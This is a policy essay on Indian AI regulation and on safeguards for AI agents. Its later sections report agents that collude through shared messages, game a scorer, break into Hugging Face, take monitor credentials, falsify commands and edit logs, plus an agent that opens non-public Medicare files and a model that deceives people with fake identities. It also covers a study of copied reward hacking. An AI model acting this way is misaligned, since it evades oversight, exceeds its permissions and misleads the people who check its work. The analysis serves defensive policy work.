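OpenAI and Anthropic are not banks, insurers or stockbrokers, so no Indian sector regulator supervises them as developers. The best reply is that regulators can influence them through the rules they set for their customers. Malhotra told banks in August that their contracts with AI suppliers must include rights to an audit and an explanation, and a credible plan for replacing the supplier. If every Indian bank insisted on these terms, a developer that refused them would lose a large market.

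The pressure would be uneven, because a big bank can negotiate but a small cooperative bank will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. The concentration that worries Jain also strengthens the suppliers, since a bank with only two or three acceptable models cannot easily reject a supplier's terms. Having hundreds of institutions test the same model separately would also be wasteful. The FREE-AI committee's proposal for a financial branch of the national AI Safety Institute could reduce this duplication if the developers cooperated.

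Pressure through customers also covers only the models that somebody in India buys. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and no bank could have protected itself from them by negotiating a better contract. The RBI can make Indian banks harder to attack and quicker to recover, which is very valuable. But no sector regulator is responsible for asking a laboratory what its unreleased models can do.

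## The case for a dedicated AI law, and the designs proposed for it

Supporters of a dedicated AI law argue first that it would cover people and companies that sector regulators miss. A statute could put duties on developers as well as the firms that use their products, and protect both job applicants and bank customers. It could also bind the government, which uses software to decide who receives welfare.

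Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, gives the example of a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. Samagra Vedika, a computer system run by the state of Telangana, had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name, and state officials accepted the match. Thousands of families lost benefits in this way and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify again. No law required anyone to explain or review the decision.

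The widow had some rights, since the Constitution forbids arbitrary action by the state and a court can overturn an official's decision. But a family that can't afford rice is unlikely to sue. A statute could have required officials to check the match before they stopped the ration, which would have cost everyone less than a lawsuit.

### What older laws and guidelines cannot do

Existing rules have little effect on many developers. MeitY has binding rules on AI-generated content, but according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, it enforces them indirectly, by threatening platforms with the loss of safe harbour. This threat doesn't work on companies that don't need the protection, such as a firm that sells a hiring tool to employers and hosts no user posts.

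Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026) criticises the IT Act for having no provisions on machine learning or algorithmic decisions, although courts have to apply it to disputes about both. That alone proves little, because a general rule can cover a technology it doesn't name. SCC Online's *Human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026) argues more persuasively that the older statutes assume software does what its code specifies. If a conventional program refuses a loan, an expert can usually find the instruction responsible. A trained model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no such instruction. The Guidelines barely explain why laws written for conventional software should suit trained models.

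The government also lacks a general power to act when a company ignores the Guidelines. In June, Business Standard's Hindi edition reported that a legal risk framework would let the government hold someone responsible when an AI tool or service broke the rules.

A ministry can also withdraw rules as quickly as it issues them. The March 2024 advisory that required permission for "unreliable" models lasted about two weeks. Its replacement was non-binding (AZB & Partners, 2025). Pattanaik objects that a single ministry writes such rules without a vote in Parliament, which makes them easy to issue and reverse. The advisory is an awkward example for him, because its demand was vague and dropping it was probably right. If the demand had been in an act, companies might have had to comply with it for years. But Parliament might also have asked what "unreliable" meant before passing it.

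A dedicated law could give companies one regulator to answer to. At present, a shopping app that arranges loans might have to deal with several. A single AI regulator would help only if it took over some of their work, because otherwise the firm would have one more regulator to answer to.

Some people who want binding duties still oppose a new statute. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* argues that India "doesn't need a giant standalone AI law just yet" and could write accountability into other laws, such as the planned Digital India Act. The government has never introduced that act, so it can't yet provide that accountability. Amending existing acts is more realistic, but Parliament would need separate amendments for hiring, welfare and other areas.

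The case for a statute is therefore strongest for developers, public bodies and industries with weak regulators, and weakest for banks, which the RBI can already direct.

### What the government has considered

The government's own ideas were more specific in the summer than in the autumn. In April its new AI Governance and Economic Group was expected to push for a single legal framework covering every company that operates or offers AI tools in India, including developers of both small and large language models. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, quotes an official who said that companies developing AI tools "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws".

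By 22 July MeitY had asked its cyber laws division to look for gaps in the IT Act, according to an Indian Express report that the exam-preparation site Anantam IAS summarises in *India’s Emerging AI Law*. Officials were reportedly examining several questions:

- How far may an AI agent act by itself, and may it keep and reuse data after it finishes a task?
- Should anyone who makes synthetic media from a person's face or voice need that person's consent?
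- Who is liable when a model causes harm? The ministry asked two private-sector legal experts to prepare separate frameworks.
- How should the RBI and SEBI help to run regulatory sandboxes in finance and public services?

Outlook Business's *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* adds ownership of the data that AI systems process. Business Standard's Hindi edition reported the same day that companies launching new AI services in India might have to follow a broad risk framework.

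The question about consent goes beyond the labelling rules that MeitY issued in February, because the person in a fake video may not want it to exist even if it is labelled. The question about agents is more relevant to the dangers that Sitharaman and Krishnan described. Yet Ashwini Vaishnaw included neither the autonomy of agents nor the liability of developers in his list of topics for the consultation paper in October, though he may have meant to cover both under "safety".

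### Bills from members of Parliament

The most complete proposal already before Parliament came from Bharti Pardhi, a member of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). According to the Lok Sabha's official record, *The Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025*, she asked leave to introduce a bill creating an accountability framework for AI in decision-making, surveillance and algorithmic systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, including authorisation of services* dates this to 5 December 2025, while Mondaq's *Moving towards responsible and ethical use of AI* gives 17 December. The earlier date is probably correct, because the Lok Sabha normally takes up private members' bills on Fridays and only 5 December was a Friday.

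Pardhi's bill would apply to developers, deployers and users. According to SCC Online's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025*, its main institution would be an independent Ethics Committee, and high-risk systems would have to pass an ethical review. Thyagarajan's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore* reports that penalties of up to ₹5 crore (₹50 million) could apply to unauthorised AI surveillance, discriminatory algorithmic decisions, and failure to make AI-driven processes transparent.

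The bill has almost no chance of passing. Tech Jack Solutions' *India AI Ethics & Accountability Bill 2025* notes that Parliament last enacted a private member's bill in 1970. Such bills matter mainly because the government can borrow clauses from them and because they show what worries members of its own party.

In August 2026 another BJP member, Baijayant Panda, prepared two narrower bills. They would have required parental consent for children under 13 on social media and penalised the misuse of deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). Panda was due to introduce them on 7 August but could not because the House adjourned, according to Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026). A deepfake law would be much easier to draft than a general AI law because it deals with one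 recognisable harm, but it would not help people harmed by AI in other ways, such as the widow in Hyderabad.

### Proposals from outside government, and their foreign models

Most of the outside proposals borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most ordinary software alone. The act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Pattanaik wants India to classify AI uses by risk, as the act does, learn from Europe's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, recommends studying both the European act and South Korea's, and is particularly concerned with protecting workers.

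Neither model has been tested much. The European act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with its bans taking effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. India would thus be copying the least tested part of the act. South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines.

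Others worry about importing foreign law at all. Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon warned MeitY in *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) that standards from richer countries might overlook the more pressing needs of the Global South. On 4 October 2026, experts gave a similar warning about an American AI pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), and asked for rules that suit India's own problems with deepfakes and cyberattacks. The objection is more persuasive about details than about basic principles. A test designed in Brussels for name-matching systems, for instance, might not check whether they can tell apart two people with similar Telugu names. But people in India have as much use as Europeans for being told the reason for a decision.

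Pattanaik would also build on India's public digital infrastructure, the shared systems for identity and payments. The government could, for example, require AI agents to pass a safety check before connecting to them. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (18 September 2026) likewise urged the government to use this moment to set an example for other emerging economies.

The other proposals differ mainly in how much AI they would cover. In *From Brussels to New Delhi*, Giridhar and Singh call for some standards for every AI model, while a proposal in The Sunday Guardian targets high-risk systems and the largest models. Ajay Kumar's October column in Business Standard focused on what a system can do rather than what people use it for.

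| Proposal | What it would cover | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Government plans, April to July 2026 | AI that companies offer in India | A risk framework, with possible limits on agents |
| Pardhi's bill, December 2025 | AI in decisions and surveillance | Ethical review of high-risk systems; transparency |
| Pattanaik, September 2026 | Public and private systems, sorted by risk | The same standard for the state as for business |
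| The Sunday Guardian | High-risk systems and large general-purpose models | Documented risk assessments throughout a system's life |
| Giridhar and Singh | All AI models | Standards for transparency, explainability and accuracy |
| Bar and Bench | High-risk uses, through existing laws | Independent audits and human oversight |
| Ajay Kumar, October 2026 | Systems above set levels of capability | Tests that become stricter as capability rises |

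### What counts as AI, and what triggers a duty

Pardhi's bill defines AI as systems that perform human-like tasks, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is so broad that it might cover a simple scorecard that adds points for income and past repayments, because loan officers used to do that job by hand. But if the definition were narrow, a company could redesign its product to fall just outside it.

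Broad coverage does little harm if most of the covered systems face no duties, but Giridhar and Singh's proposal would be burdensome because it puts duties on all of them. They have a good reason for this, since people need some recourse when an opaque system treats them unfairly, whatever the system is called. But a spam filter and a parole tool don't need the same level of explanation. A duty to explain a decision when somebody asks would address much of their concern with less burden than paperwork for every model.

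The bigger choice is whether duties should depend on a system's use or its capability. Regulating by use focuses effort where people are likely to get hurt, and a company can usually tell whether it sells software for hiring or for games. Capability is harder to measure, but the use of a general-purpose model can change quickly. Kumar made this point with the example of a customer-service system that gains the ability to change a company's operations.

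The two cases that feature most in the Indian debate show why neither approach is enough alone. A law based on use would have covered Telangana's welfare system, but it would probably have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them and had not put them to commercial use. A law based on capability could have covered those agents, but the Telangana system, which confused two men's names, would fall far below any sensible threshold.

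India therefore needs both triggers if it wants to deal with both dangers. The proposal in The Sunday Guardian comes closest, because it covers both high-risk systems and large general-purpose models. Their providers would have to assess risks before deployment, after significant updates and when serious incidents occur. If "deployment" means release to customers, however, the first assessment might come too late to address dangers during a laboratory's own testing. For the most capable models, it should come before internal tests in which an agent could reach the internet.

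### Testing, and who does it

The escapes over the summer renewed the argument in India about independent testing, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Developers know their systems best and can test them most cheaply. But they lose money if a product fails its assessment, so a law that relies on developers' own assessments needs someone else to check a sample of those assessments.

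Bar and Bench prefers independent audits for systems used in policing, credit scoring and welfare. An independent auditor has less reason than the company to overlook a fault, but may still have some because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by bond issuers gave many risky bonds excellent ratings. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging the company.

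Review by a public committee, as in Pardhi's bill, avoids that conflict but could create a long queue. If 2,000 lenders each submitted one credit model and a single team reviewed one model per working day, the team would need eight years to finish, assuming 250 working days a year. Most of the models would be out of date by then. Such a committee could review a few unusual systems, but it would need a large staff or outside auditors for ordinary ones.

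Frontier models are different because few people can test them properly. The AI Safety Institute is the natural place to gather those people in India, but the Guidelines gave it no power to demand a model from a developer. A statute, unlike guidance, could oblige developers to give the institute access before release, although forcing a foreign laboratory to comply is a separate problem.

### Who is liable, and how much they pay

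Several companies may contribute to one harmful decision. A developer trains the model, another firm builds it into a product, and a bank or hospital uses the product. Manish Mohta, who runs the technology firm Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties".

When liability is shared, the amount a victim recovers can depend on whether each company owes only its own share or can be made to pay the whole amount. Suppose a faulty model costs a borrower ₹200,000, a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the lender 30%, and the developer has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the borrower receives ₹60,000. If the borrower may claim the whole amount from either company, the lender pays ₹200,000 and has to try to recover ₹140,000 from the developer.

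The second rule is better for victims and gives lenders a reason to choose suppliers carefully. It is harsh on a small lender that bought a model in good faith, but the borrower had even less chance of spotting the fault. Anantam IAS suggests instead that liability should follow each company's control, knowledge and contribution to the harm. That is a fair way for the companies to split the compensation, but a borrower should not have to investigate all this before being compensated.

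A flat maximum fine falls much harder on small companies than on large ones. The ₹50 million maximum in Pardhi's bill would take a quarter of the income of a lender that earns ₹200 million a year, but only 0.025% of the income of a technology company that earns ₹200 billion. The European act avoids this by tying fines to worldwide turnover, up to 3% for most breaches of the high-risk duties. At that rate the lender would risk ₹6 million and the technology company ₹6 billion. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or roughly ₹2 million. A large developer could easily pay that, so the Korean act depends on companies caring about their reputation or their relations with the government.

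A sensible compromise would let the RBI fine banks and a new AI regulator fine only the developers, public bodies and firms that no other regulator supervises.

### One credit model under two designs

Suppose a small non-bank lender buys a credit-scoring model from a start-up and uses it to decide on personal loans. The model gives unfairly low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, and neither company has noticed. Pardhi's bill seems aimed at such cases, since JurisHour's *AI Accountability Bill 2025* lists credit assessment among the uses that prompted it. A law that followed Pattanaik's advice to copy the European duties would also cover the model, but would divide responsibility differently.

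| Question | Pardhi's bill | A law with the EU's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the model covered? | It does a human-like task in decision-making | It judges whether people are creditworthy |
| What happens before use? | An ethical review, if the model counts as high risk | The start-up checks and documents the model itself; the lender assesses its effect on people's rights |
| Who should find the bias? | Developer and deployer both have duties | Mainly the start-up, which must examine its data for bias; the lender must monitor the results |
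| What can a refused applicant expect? | Transparency about the AI-driven process | A notice that AI was involved, and an explanation on request |
| What is the largest fine? | ₹50 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower for a small firm |

The European design gives the start-up more duties, because it built the model and can correct it for every customer at once. Pardhi's design provides a check by someone other than the start-up, who might catch a bias the start-up did not look for. This design would work well only if the Ethics Committee had enough expert staff.

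Either law would affect the start-up more than the lender. The RBI's guidance on model risk already covers non-bank lenders and the models they buy, as IAPP noted when the draft appeared in June, but the start-up has no such supervisor. A capability-based law of the kind Kumar proposed would apply to neither company, because the model can only score borrowers.

If the lender replaced the model with an agent that was built on a frontier system and could interview applicants and send them money, all three designs might apply. The lender would then need to know how far an agent may act by itself, a question MeitY raised in July, and none of the proposals gives a precise limit.

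### The cost to small firms

Outlook Business expects companies to spend more on monitoring, risk assessment and documentation under a new law. Much of this cost is fixed, so it hurts small firms most. If an audit cost ₹2 million, a lender making 5,000 loans a year would pay ₹400 per loan, while a bank making five million would pay ₹0.40. The lender might raise its interest rates or give up on the model, and its larger rivals would gain customers without having done anything better.

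IAPP reports that in early June the RBI gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from frontier AI. That left less than four weeks for work that many small institutions had presumably never done. A new statute that required similar information in a different format would waste their time.

Supporters reply that regulation builds trust, which leads more people to use AI. Shrish Anand Lal of the software firm MiFiX.ai told Outlook Business that companies would cope better if they designed governance into their systems from the start instead of treating it as a compliance exercise. This advice suits a company that has yet to build its product better than one that bought its software three years ago. The gain in trust is also much harder to measure than the cost of audits.

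Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake. A borrower wrongly refused a loan is no better off because the lender is small, and big companies could move risky work into small subsidiaries. Bar and Bench's more careful proposal would exempt simple applications such as translation and let start-ups test riskier ones in sandboxes. It would also reward responsible developers with tax breaks, preference in government purchasing and faster certification.

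Sandboxes carry their own risk because they test products on real customers. Anantam IAS recommends limiting the number of users, the value of transactions and the length of the trial, and compensating anyone harmed. With these safeguards, a sandbox could spare a start-up much of the cost of a full assessment until it knows whether its product works. The law could reduce costs further by letting every lender that buys a model rely on the same audit. In the example above, 100 lenders sharing the ₹2 million audit would pay ₹20,000 each, or ₹4 a loan.

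### Power for the state

Critics of a dedicated law also fear that a government could use it to restrict political speech. If companies need official approval to release a model, officials could refuse or delay approval for a chatbot that criticises ministers, and companies would soon learn to avoid political subjects. Vague rules against harmful content could have the same effect, because a cautious platform would remove lawful satire along with dangerous fakes.

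The March 2024 advisory makes this fear reasonable, because MeitY asked for exactly this kind of permission based on a notice it had written itself. Digital Policy Alert classes Pardhi's bill as including the authorisation of services, so the idea has outlasted the advisory.

But the advisory also supports the case for a law, because MeitY issued it without one. The ministry can already put pressure on platforms through safe harbour, and this spring's draft rules would let it do so through advisories. An act could replace this loosely defined power with a narrower one by listing the grounds for blocking a model, setting a deadline for each decision and allowing appeals to a court. Whether it would do so depends on the drafting, and MeitY would write the first draft of a law that could reduce its own power.

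Critics worry about giving the state too much power over companies, while Pattanaik worries that companies face rules and the state does not. A good law could address both concerns, but India's most recent precedent, the data-protection act of 2023, is discouraging because it lets the central government exempt agencies it names on grounds such as security and public order. Under an AI act with a similar clause, a small lender could be fined for a biased credit model while a police force used a more biased model without explaining it to anyone. Such an exemption would be hard to reconcile with Pattanaik's principle that the state should meet the same standard as business.

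## What safeguards commentators wanted for AI agents

The proposals for a law did not settle how much an AI agent should be allowed to do alone, and Indian newspapers took up that question in September 2026. Most of the people who wrote or gave interviews about it focused on what an agent should be able to access, who should check it and how to stop it, and spent little time on human extinction. Much of their worry came from a break-in two months earlier.

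### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an attacker had used an AI agent to breach its systems. Five days later it emerged that no human had taken part, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026).

To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a security puzzle. Some of the puzzles turned out to be impossible. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files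 there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents mostly seem to have been looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check their method, and OpenAI had never set up such a check.

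The investigators had six days on site and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators used AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though they said it was often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings are better evidence of the scale of the failure than of what would have prevented it.

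The break-in was not an isolated lapse. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, recount that agents had passed notes in the same way during an earlier training run. Those agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server. Days after the attack, agents obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

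### What Indian commentators asked for

Balaraman Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the AI Governance Guidelines, a voluntary framework that MeitY had published less than a year before his article of 20 September with Jayat Joshi. They still think the Guidelines are well designed, but they want independent checks on systems, tiered rules on access, mandatory reporting of incidents, and experts whose full-time job is to measure, monitor and inspect.

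Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, told Business Standard on 23 September that frontier and high-risk AI needs an independent regulator able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He said lower-risk applications could continue under voluntary standards. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, replied in the same article that India mostly deploys other people's models and that a blanket law could burden start-ups. He would make rules binding where companies use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, but keep them voluntary for the models themselves until an Indian laboratory trains a model at frontier scale.

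Both men want binding rules for an agent that decides on loans, but they disagree about whether India should regulate the model inside it. Regulating the model would matter a great deal for a system like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but very little for a faulty loan agent.

The Hindustan Times editorial *AI security needs to get much more robust* (28 September 2026) argued that nobody can truly control a system once it starts finding loopholes on its own. In a Business Standard opinion piece, *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (15 September 2026), Nitin Desai wrote that India needs a policy framework to avoid dependence on others and keep some control over AI.

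In October, Rajesh Seth's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) described a case closer to everyday use. Australia's prime minister said that on 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. The agent had reportedly been given the harmless task of finding public information about spending on medicines, but apparently went beyond it when the portal didn't supply the information. Seth worried about India's election platform, which by the government's count blocked more than 6.8 million malicious hits on one counting day in May.

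### How an agent works, and where each safeguard acts

Suppose a small pharmacy uses an agent to reorder medicines that are running low. The agent works in a loop:

1. **Goal.** The owner types an instruction, such as "restock anything we will run out of this week".
2. **Plan.** The model writes out some steps: read the stock records, compare suppliers' prices, place orders.
3. **Tool call.** The model produces a request to use a tool, for example to open the stock file. The model itself only writes text. Ordinary software around it reads the request and carries it out.
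4. **Result.** The software hands the contents of the file back to the model.
5. **Next step.** The model reads the result and chooses another tool call, changes its plan or decides that it has finished.

The best place for a safeguard is between the agent's request and the software that carries it out. A check there can refuse a payment whatever the reason for the request, so the pharmacy does not need to know whether the agent was confused, deceived or trying to cheat.

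| Safeguard | Where it acts | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Before the agent starts work | Testers see whether it obeys false instructions on a supplier's website |
| Narrow permissions | At the tool call | It can open stock records but not patients' records |
| Spending limit | At the tool call | It can spend at most ₹20,000 a day |
| Human approval | Before an irreversible tool call | The owner confirms the first order from any new supplier |
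| Identity | At the tool call, for the other side | The supplier can see which pharmacy the agent buys for |
| Activity log | After each call and result | The owner can trace a wrong order |
| Shutdown | At any point | The owner can cut off its access to everything |

### Permissions and spending limits

Many companies were already restricting their agents when the September warnings came. Sharda Tickoo of the security firm TrendAI wanted them to limit the "blast radius" of a wrong decision by using several specialised agents instead of one with full access, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). For example, a pharmacy's ordering agent couldn't leak patients' records if it had no access to them.

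Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and somebody has to set those permissions and update them as the work changes. In a survey of 500 large companies worldwide by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research, almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

Permissions fail when an agent finds access that nobody gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Even a company that restricts its own agents perfectly can't stop outsiders from exposing credentials. This partly supports the pessimistic Hindustan Times editorial, but "truly controlled" is too high a standard. Permissions are worth having even though some agents get around them.

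Arun Ramchandran of the engineering firm QBurst thought most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. This precaution is underrated. If a pharmacy uses a model just capable enough to manage its stock records, the model is less likely to get around a restriction, and the pharmacy saves money.

Spending limits are simpler still. With a cap of ₹20,000 a day, the owner knows the most that one agent can waste in a day. The cap will occasionally delay a genuine order that exceeds it. Limiting each payment but not the day's total would fail, because an agent could split a large purchase into small ones. Losses can also add up across agents, so 1,000 agents with the same fault and the same cap could lose ₹20 million in a day. A spending cap also doesn't prevent non-financial harm, such as a leaked medical record.

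In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, the practitioner Max Hemingway (2026) tested spending ceilings and three ways to stop or pause an agent. He recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning that the agent stops if the control itself breaks. This will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly, which is acceptable for one that handles money.

### Approval by people who may not be reading

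Seth reports that Australia's cyber agency recommends human oversight of sensitive actions. Human approval matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending money to a stranger or deleting records. It gives a person a last chance to catch a mistake and ensures that someone can answer for the decision.

Approval fails as a safeguard when people approve requests without reading them. If the pharmacy's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the owner would need 6 hours and 40 minutes a day and will soon start clicking "yes" to everything. Asking less often can make approval safer. If the agent asks only about new suppliers and unusually large orders, there might be five requests a day, which take ten minutes to check.

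An agent's description of what it is about to do can mislead even a careful reader. In a summary of the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But in a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient and the amount directly from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

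### Logs, and knowing whose agent it is

A log lets people discover a problem, trace its cause and reverse what they can, though it prevents nothing by itself. India seems to need this badly. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), CERT-In found that most companies targeted by AI models and agents did not know they had been breached.

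Logs cost little to store, but analysing them can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days to analyse the Hugging Face records. OpenAI provided the credits free. Few pharmacies could afford that, though a pharmacy's agent would also produce far fewer records. Logs can also expose customers' private information to whoever reads them.

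Tampering is the more serious weakness. Agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Every case they spotted was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Some agents also edited the logs they could reach, which had no effect because OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere. So a company should store its logs where the agent can't change them, as Hemingway also advises. That isn't enough if the agent can falsify an action before the log records it, so the pharmacy should also compare the logged payments with its bank statement.

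In *Agentic AI*, the opposition MP Manish Tewari (2026) drew attention in November to a case that Britain's AI Security Institute had revealed in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used several fake identities to deceive real people while trying to plant malicious code in a public software project. When challenged, it altered its earlier records and considered adopting a new identity.

An identity system would give each agent a credential that links it to a responsible person or company. Suppliers could then refuse orders from unknown agents, and the police would know whom to ask about a harmful one. Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a cyberlaw conference in India, says investigators may currently find an agent, which has no body or voice, harder to trace than a human hacker.

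Registration would cost small firms some money and reduce everyone's privacy to some extent. It would also work best on agents that follow the rules, since a hostile agent can steal a credential or pose as a person. Identifying agents is more practical in payments, where every transfer already comes from an account in somebody's name, than on the open internet. Elsewhere, defences that work without identifying the attacker are more useful. When suspected agents probed Canadian government websites in September, officials told the public that their defences were designed to block malicious activity whatever its source, and they saw no sign of a successful breach.

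### Testing an agent that can cheat on the test

Padmanabhuni wanted testing to reflect Indian conditions, including language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and income. A foreign developer may not have checked whether its agent understands a customer from rural Bihar, but an Indian tester could check this before customers use the agent. Mangalwedhe agreed that the ability to test AI independently was the immediate priority.

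In November, CERT-In issued guidelines for AI security audits with four tiers of risk. The requirements for high-risk and critical systems are the same for start-ups as for large firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). That is sensible from the victim's point of view but expensive for a small company. The guidelines do not mention their legal basis, when they apply or any penalty for ignoring them, so it is hard to tell how much they will change.

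The Hugging Face break-in made people want more testing, but it happened during a test, and the agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer. Ravindran and Joshi point out that testers have to switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, and that in this case nothing was left to observe the agents. A test of a dangerous ability therefore needs stronger containment than ordinary use does. It also needs people to watch how the agent gets its score, since a good score may only reflect skill at cheating.

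### Stopping an agent, and cleaning up afterwards

A way to shut agents down is the most popular safeguard and probably the most overrated. Sitharaman's circuit breakers are an automatic version of it. Tickoo considers a kill switch the last line of defence, but Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, declares the kill switch dead and argues for containment instead.

"Dead" is an exaggeration, because a payment agent that has gone wrong needs to stop, but somebody has to know that it has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents began posting messages on 8 July and attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and lost access only on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

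Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the pharmacy's agent has paid for an order but not recorded it, switching it off leaves the owner with ₹15,000 missing and no explanation. Hemingway therefore adds quarantine, which isolates a suspect agent, and rollback, which reverses its recent changes. Rollback can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

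### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Most of these safeguards are designed for an agent working alone, but the agents at OpenAI worked in a large group. Vaid (2026) tested how much the presence of other agents affects an agent's behavior in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The Harvard Business School study includes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid registered the designs in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

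Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions banned cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work. These are the results for the model that Vaid used most, from several separate experiments:

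| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A company that tested this model alone would see a cheating rate of 7% and might then deploy it where the rate is 94%. The reviewer's result is nearly as worrying. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat anyway. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the code itself also shows them a method that works.

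In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone also cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence. Companies should be careful about telling an agent exactly which check its work has to pass.

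Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked better before the system had accepted the cheat (20% cheated) than afterwards (82%).

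Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be a simple way to remove most of the effect.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Buyers may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem by choosing the right model. Brand is not a reliable guide, though. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

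About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show that 94% of payment agents would copy a fraud. But they are a good reason to test agents in groups, and to mark work as accepted only after it has passed checks that the agents can't see. They also complicate the case for logs, because agents could learn how to cheat from records that help investigators. Agents probably shouldn't be able to read one another's logs unless their work requires it.

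### The case for using agents sooner

Critics of Jacob Coxon's warning replied that agents remain under human control and that people can shut them down. The break-in weakens that argument. A stronger one is that OpenAI was deliberately testing its agents' ability to attack software, which few Indian shops want in an agent, and that most of the agents ran on a model it had not released. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

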